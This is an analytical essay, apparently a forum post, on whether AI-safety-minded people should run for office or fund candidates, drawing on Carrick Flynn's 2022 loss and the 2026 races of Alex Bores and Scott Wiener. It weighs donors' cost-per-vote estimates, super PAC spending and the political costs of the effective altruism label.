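The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus takes a victory lap after underdog win in Oregon* (2022) supports parts of both accounts. BOLD PAC had recruited Salinas and helped her hire staff before Protect Our Future began spending, so Flynn would have faced a well-supported opponent anyway. But BOLD PAC decided to pay for ads only after House Majority PAC backed Flynn. Its chair, Ruben Gallego, said House Majority PAC had "overplayed their hand in thinking that we wouldn't respond". If House Majority PAC backed Flynn because of Bankman-Fried's $6 million gift, then Bankman-Fried, Flynn's main backer, helped provoke the spending that Yglesias put down to coincidence.

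Yglesias was also wrong about how rare the opportunity was. Several other Hispanic Democrats won House seats for the first time that November, including Delia Ramirez in Illinois, Greg Casar in Texas and Robert Garcia, whom Protect Our Future had supported.

BOLD PAC's ads probably didn't decide the race. To account for Salinas's lead, they would have had to supply half of her votes, or a quarter if all of those votes came from Flynn. Either would be a remarkably large effect for three weeks of ads that cost about a ninth of what the groups backing Flynn spent. Still, the first ads for Salinas probably did more per dollar than the last ads for Flynn, since voters knew less about her. Her own poll had her at 18% in early May, a week after BOLD PAC's ads started. That was up from West's March poll, but the two polls were too far apart to tell how much of the rise came before the ads.

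### The attack ads

Protect Our Future's late attacks on Salinas were mainly about her past work as a lobbyist. A Forum reader found one of the ads and tried to trace its claims to their sources.

| Claim or theme in the ad | What the reader found |
|---|---|
| Work for the chemical industry | Salinas spent a year at the chemical manufacturers' trade association in the 1990s |
| "Drug Company Lobbyist" | The cited article described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions and other left-leaning groups |
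| Rising drug prices | Insurers' drug costs rose 23% between 2013 and 2014, but the source didn't mention Salinas |
| Money from a company she lobbied for | The ad named no company; the likeliest was Express Scripts, one of her 11 clients in 2014, which gave her $250 in 2018 |

The reader called the ad "very misleading", and several others who had supported Flynn agreed. The drug claim did have some basis. Express Scripts manages prescription benefits for employers and insurers, and critics have long accused such companies of raising drug prices. A Facebook version called Salinas "a lobbyist for a corporation accused of driving up drug prices", according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days*. That wording is easier to defend than "Drug Company Lobbyist", since Express Scripts doesn't make drugs. It also doesn't contradict her campaign's statement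 that she had never advocated for a pharmaceutical company.

The ads may have lost Flynn some votes, and Salinas used the attacks to raise money, but they can't explain much of the 18.5-point gap. Oregon votes by mail, so many people had probably returned their ballots before the ads started, and Salinas already led in her own poll.

### Did the money hurt him overall?

Flynn probably got more votes with the outside money than he would have without it. The other newcomers' results give a rough idea of how he might have done without it. Reynolds, who had run for Congress before but never held office, got 11.3% despite his own heavy spending. West, who spent close to $1 million, and Kathleen Harder, who had much less, got about 8% each. Flynn had a good life story and plenty of donations, so he might have beaten all of them without a super PAC, but nothing suggests he would have reached the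 18.5% he got.

Crypto money itself didn't put off most voters either. Monahan (2022), in *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon*, noted that Reynolds and West had both paid for their campaigns with crypto fortunes. Together with Flynn, they received 26,661 votes, slightly more than Salinas. Many of those voters may not have known where the money came from, but Flynn's were the most likely to have heard.

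The later spending, by contrast, brought no visible gain after March and may have cost him votes. Flynn's weaknesses as a candidate and the source of his money both mattered more than the attack ads, and probably more than BOLD PAC, but there is no good way to rank the first two. The funding became the story partly because voters knew so little else about him, and local allies could have vouched for him when reporters asked about the billionaire. A well-known state legislator with $10 million from a single donor would have been a useful comparison, but Protect Our Future didn't back anyone like that.

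## Should people worried about AI risk run for office?

The best argument for running is that one member of Congress can achieve a lot on a subject the other members neglect. Eric Neyman, who organises a group that ranks political donations by their effect on the long-term future, made this case in October 2025 for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator. Neyman thought a representative who put AI safety first could plausibly secure $1 billion for it from the annual federal budget of about $7 trillion. Such a member could also add safety provisions to larger AI bills, or sponsor a major bill if the public became frightened enough to want one. A seat in the House can also lead to a more powerful job, and Neyman thought that Bores, once in Congress, would have a 4% chance of becoming a senator and a 4% chance of reaching the cabinet.

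After Flynn's defeat, Daniel Eth guessed that over 30% of American EAs could have a better than 20% chance of winning a seat if they spent years preparing locally. Flynn hadn't done that preparation, so his 18.5-point loss doesn't refute the guess. Bores is a better test because he grew up in the Manhattan district where he was running, had sat in the State Assembly for almost three years, and had a reputation for getting bills passed. Neyman, who was urging people to donate to Bores's campaign, put his chances at 20%. So for Eth to be right, over 30% of American EAs would have to be able to become candidates about as strong as Bores.

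A 20% chance is only average for a candidate in a field of five, but getting into the race is harder. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of winning local office and then a 50% chance that a suitable seat opens within a few years. They would need an 80% chance of winning the congressional primary to have a 20% chance overall. Eth's guess is more believable if he meant people whose preparation had already gone well, but then it is less useful to anyone deciding whether to start.

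Money is a poor substitute for that preparation. Saikat Chakrabarti, a former congressional aide, spent about $8.85 million running for a San Francisco seat in 2026 and came third in the June primary with 17.9% of the vote, according to Mission Local's *$211 per vote* (2026).

### Four conditions

In 2026, a sceptic writing for other AI safety donors said candidates had to meet four conditions to expect the donors' support. The candidate must be good on AI safety and visibly qualified for the job, the race must be winnable, and the office must either be important or offer a credible path to an important government role by about 2033. The sceptic thought few people met all four. AI safety people who run for high office out of the blue usually lack the qualifications and can't win, while a seat in a state legislature usually isn't important enough, especially for someone first running in 2028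 or later.

The deadline is tight even for someone who does everything right. Bores launched his Assembly campaign in March 2022 and reached a congressional primary in June 2026. A newcomer who started in 2028 and kept to that schedule would reach a congressional primary in 2032 and take office in January 2033 as one of the most junior members of the House. One defeat, or an incumbent who did not retire, would delay their entry to Congress past the deadline. People who expect the important decisions about AI to come later can allow more time.

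The argument's main weakness is that it underrates state legislatures. Bores and Scott Wiener, a California state senator, became important to AI safety donors because of state laws they had written. Wiener's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans, passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The next year, the governor signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for companies building the most advanced models, though New York's governor weakened it before signing it in December 2025. Other states have since used SB 53 and the RAISE Act as templates, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*.

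A seat in a state legislature could lose much of this value if Congress passed a law overriding the states' AI rules, as much of the AI industry wants. The opportunity may not last, but for now a state seat is both the usual preparation for Congress and a place to write AI law.

### The numbers for Bores

Many donors drew the same practical conclusion as the sceptic and looked for legislators who had already proved themselves. After applying his lesson from Flynn to Bores, jefftk gave to several other candidates and decided to make political donations his main form of giving. He reasoned that an ordinary donor's money is unusually useful there, because a billionaire can't legally give a candidate more than anyone else can, and most charitable money can't go to candidates at all. He found the change rather depressing because it took him further from helping the world's poorest people.

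Neyman's estimate for Bores was much more detailed than anything donors had for Flynn. The district is safely Democratic, so only the primary mattered, and Neyman expected about 90,000 votes.

| Step | Neyman's figure |
|---|---|
| Chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% |
| Cost of 1,000 more votes, at $300 each | $300,000 |
| Cost of one percentage point of winning chance | about $190,000 |
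| The same, if launch-day money is worth 2.5 times as much | about $75,000 |
| The same, if hostile super PAC spending cancels a tenth of the benefit | about $85,000 |

Launch-day donations get the bonus because a strong first total attracts endorsements and discourages rivals. At $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, a maximum donation of $7,000 had about a 1-in-1,200 chance of putting Bores in Congress. The $300 per vote is the least certain figure. Neyman usually assumes $100 for a primary, a figure he admits has no good source, and he tripled it because New York is expensive and Bores would be well funded.

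He then estimated how much a win for Bores would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. He thought the risk was 5 percentage points lower if the US government handled AI wisely rather than unwisely. He assumed that Congress had 10% of the government's influence and that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, then doubled the result for what Bores might do in later jobs. By this estimate, a win would lower the risk by 1 in 5,000, and a $7,000 donation would lower it by about 1 in 6 million.

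The 2% is the most doubtful figure. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share would be just under 0.2%. Neyman was therefore assuming that Bores would matter about ten times as much on AI as the average member. That is possible for an expert on a neglected subject, but it becomes less likely as more members take it up.

Neyman revised his estimate in April 2026, when outside groups were spending heavily. He now estimated that $3,500 would bring about five votes and raise Bores's chances by a little over 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, each percentage point would cost more than $300,000, about four times as much as on launch day. He still recommended giving, partly because he had come to think a win would be worth more.

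### New York and San Francisco

The outside groups got involved because of AI. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants lighter AI regulation, made Bores its main target in November 2025. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Groups favouring stricter rules, some with ties to the AI company Anthropic, spent money to defend him.

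Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, by 35.0% to 39.1%. PACs supporting Bores spent $19.26 million and Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Those figures leave out $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave to a super PAC supporting Lasher, his former aide. Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high-profile Manhattan congressional seat* included that money in a total of more than $39 million. Bloomberg's money brought spending against Bores or for Lasher to about $18.2 million, nearly as much as the PACs spent for Bores.

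The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Calvin thought the backlash had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Neyman also thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances, by getting him sympathetic national coverage. But both wanted him to win, and a little-known candidate with money usually rises in the polls anyway. Still, Leading the Future didn't celebrate his defeat, and an anonymous source familiar with its strategy thought it unlikely to run such a negative campaign against anyone else, according to a news report republished by Encode.

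Wiener did better. He announced his run for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat two weeks before she said she was retiring, and Neyman gave him about a 30% chance. He led the June primary with 40.7%. In November he beat Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). His side had spent at least $18 million to Chan's $5 million. *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) credits all three advantages.

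| | Flynn, 2022 | Bores, 2026 | Wiener, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected experience | None | State legislator since 2023 | City supervisor from 2011, state senator since 2016 |
| Local ties | Grew up in Oregon, back since 2020 | Grew up in the district | In San Francisco since 1997 |
| Money on his side | $14.3 million | $19.3 million from PACs, plus his campaign's own | At least $18 million |
| Main opposition | Party establishment, $1.4 million from BOLD PAC | $8.2 million in attacks, $10 million for Lasher | Pelosi's endorsement of Chan, $5 million |
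| Result | Lost by 18.5 points | Lost by 4.1 points | Won |

The more experienced candidates did better, as Eth would have predicted, but three races are too few to prove that experience helps. By February 2026, only 12% of Bores's contributions had come from inside the district, and most came from outside New York City. Like Flynn, he had the support of a crypto billionaire, Chris Larsen of Ripple, who committed $3.5 million. But reporters could explain the spending on Bores by describing a law he had passed.

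Bores also had more donors who chose him individually. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $186,000 in hard money to Bores and more than $110,000 to Wiener, according to Transformer.

The best-known candidates associated with AI safety in 2026 were politicians before they took up the issue. Bores first ran for the Assembly on affordability and renewable energy, and Wiener was best known for housing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and won his June race for the state Senate. Brad Carson, a former Oklahoma congressman who now advocates for AI safety, is likely to run for president, according to Political Wire's *Leading AI Safety Advocate Likely to Run for President* (2026). These careers suggest that getting successful politicians interested in AI is easier than helping AI researchers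 succeed in politics.

### Does the EA label hurt?

Eth saw no sign in 2022 that being an EA had hurt Flynn. But few voters had heard of effective altruism then, so the race was a weak test of whether the label hurts candidates. The label now has a political meaning because the Trump administration has attacked the movement for promoting AI "doom", as Forlini (2026) described in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

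Bores was open to the same attack. His donors included employees of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. But a donor network was easier to attack than a philosophy, and Transformer reported that his opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires, the same charge Flynn's rivals had made about crypto.

The EA label probably hurts some candidates more than others. In a Manhattan Democratic primary, an attack from the Trump administration might even help. A Republican candidate would have more to fear. Fiefia's win shows that a Republican can defy the White House on AI, but he wasn't known as an EA. Candidates also face a risk on the left. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, has accused the established AI safety groups of being too comfortable with AI companies, and some of Bores's own supporters worried that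 money from Coefficient Giving would put off voters who shared that view.

### When the rival agrees

Winning a seat helps only to the extent that the candidate would do better than whoever would otherwise hold it. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted to pause data centre construction. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Lasher told the two big AI companies after winning, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and pledged to pursue the same regulation as Bores.

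Neyman's calculation doesn't separately account for what Bores's rival, Lasher, would do in office. At $85,000 per percentage point of Bores's chance of winning, it compares a Bores victory with $8.5 million of other donations. If Lasher does half as much about AI as Bores would have done, electing Bores adds only half as much, so the comparison for the same gain rises to $17 million of other donations. If Lasher does 90% as much, it rises to $85 million.

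Nobody knows the right percentage, but it is probably well below 90. Co-sponsoring a bill is easier than getting it passed. In New York, the leaders of the two chambers decide which bills get a vote, and technology lobbyists were implicitly threatening to spend money against legislators who helped this one. Bores used up favours to get it through. Lasher's first priority is resisting the Trump administration, and a member can call in only so many favours.

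The same distinction applied in Oregon. Andrea Salinas would probably have voted for most pandemic spending that Democratic leaders put in front of her. Flynn's case was that such spending needs somebody to fight for it when leaders are cutting a bill, as they did in 2021. Supporters could reasonably prefer Flynn, but they stood to gain his extra effort and expertise much more often than a different vote. When a candidate's main opponent is hostile to AI regulation, a win also changes votes and is worth considerably more.

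### Working on people already in office

If the next member of Congress is likely to be sympathetic anyway, it may be better to lobby whoever wins than to run. Carol Greenough, the Oregon organiser who opposed Flynn, recommended that EAs lobby, partly for this reason. Lobbyists can approach members of both parties in every district without having lived there, and one bad election result doesn't end their work.

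The RAISE Act illustrates a limit of lobbying. Advocates can give a legislator a draft, expert advice and answers to hostile questions, but somebody in office still has to take the political risk. Neyman ranked building relationships with sitting members of Congress as the next-best use of political money after Bores, but thought donating to Bores was two or three times as good. His estimate was for donations made on the day the campaign launched. As it became more expensive in the spring to improve Bores's chances, the gap should have narrowed unless a win had also become more valuable.

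The sceptic who set the four conditions wanted instead to reduce the political risk of opposing the AI industry. Leading the Future hoped to frighten other legislators by making an example of Bores, so reassuring powerful incumbents could do more than finding new candidates. A super PAC can do this by promising to defend its allies. One such group, Public First, already backs candidates who favour stricter rules.

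The November 2026 results were encouraging for this approach. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, including $44.4 million in support of more regulation (Gage 2026, *The AI Factions*). Two of the groups had targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. But 2026 was a good year for Democrats, and groups often target candidates they already expect to lose. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, judged it unclear how much AI had affected the congressional results. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Politicians' beliefs about these results may do more to frighten or reassure them than the actual causes.

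### What it costs the person

Running takes years, and candidates face public scrutiny. Reporters looked into why Bores had left Palantir and what his father had said about Israel. A candidate also has to publicly choose a party, which could rule out jobs under an administration of the other party.

Donors face a smaller version of this problem, because campaigns must disclose the names of people who give more than $200 in total. Neyman believed the Trump administration was probably discriminating against Democratic donors in at least some jobs. He put the chance of such discrimination, under this administration or a later one, at 50%. If it happened, he thought technical researchers would lose out on a government job because of their donations 20% of the time, and governance researchers 40% of the time.

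From this he derived a rule for deciding whether to donate the maximum. The calculation is the chance that a person will seek a government job, multiplied by the value of having them there as a fraction of the value of having Bores in Congress. A technical researcher should donate the maximum if the result is below 2%, and a governance researcher if it is below 1%. Someone with a 10% chance of seeking a job and 3% of Bores's value gets 0.3%, so they should give. A policy researcher with a 50% chance and 2% of Bores's value gets 1%, which is exactly at the threshold.

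Neyman was very unsure of these inputs, but the rule sensibly discourages small donations. A $250 gift exposes the donor on the public record almost as much as a $7,000 gift does, and it helps the candidate far less. He advised people working on AI safety who hadn't recently donated to Democrats to give a lot or nothing, and told junior policy researchers in Washington who might want a federal job to keep their names off the public donor list.
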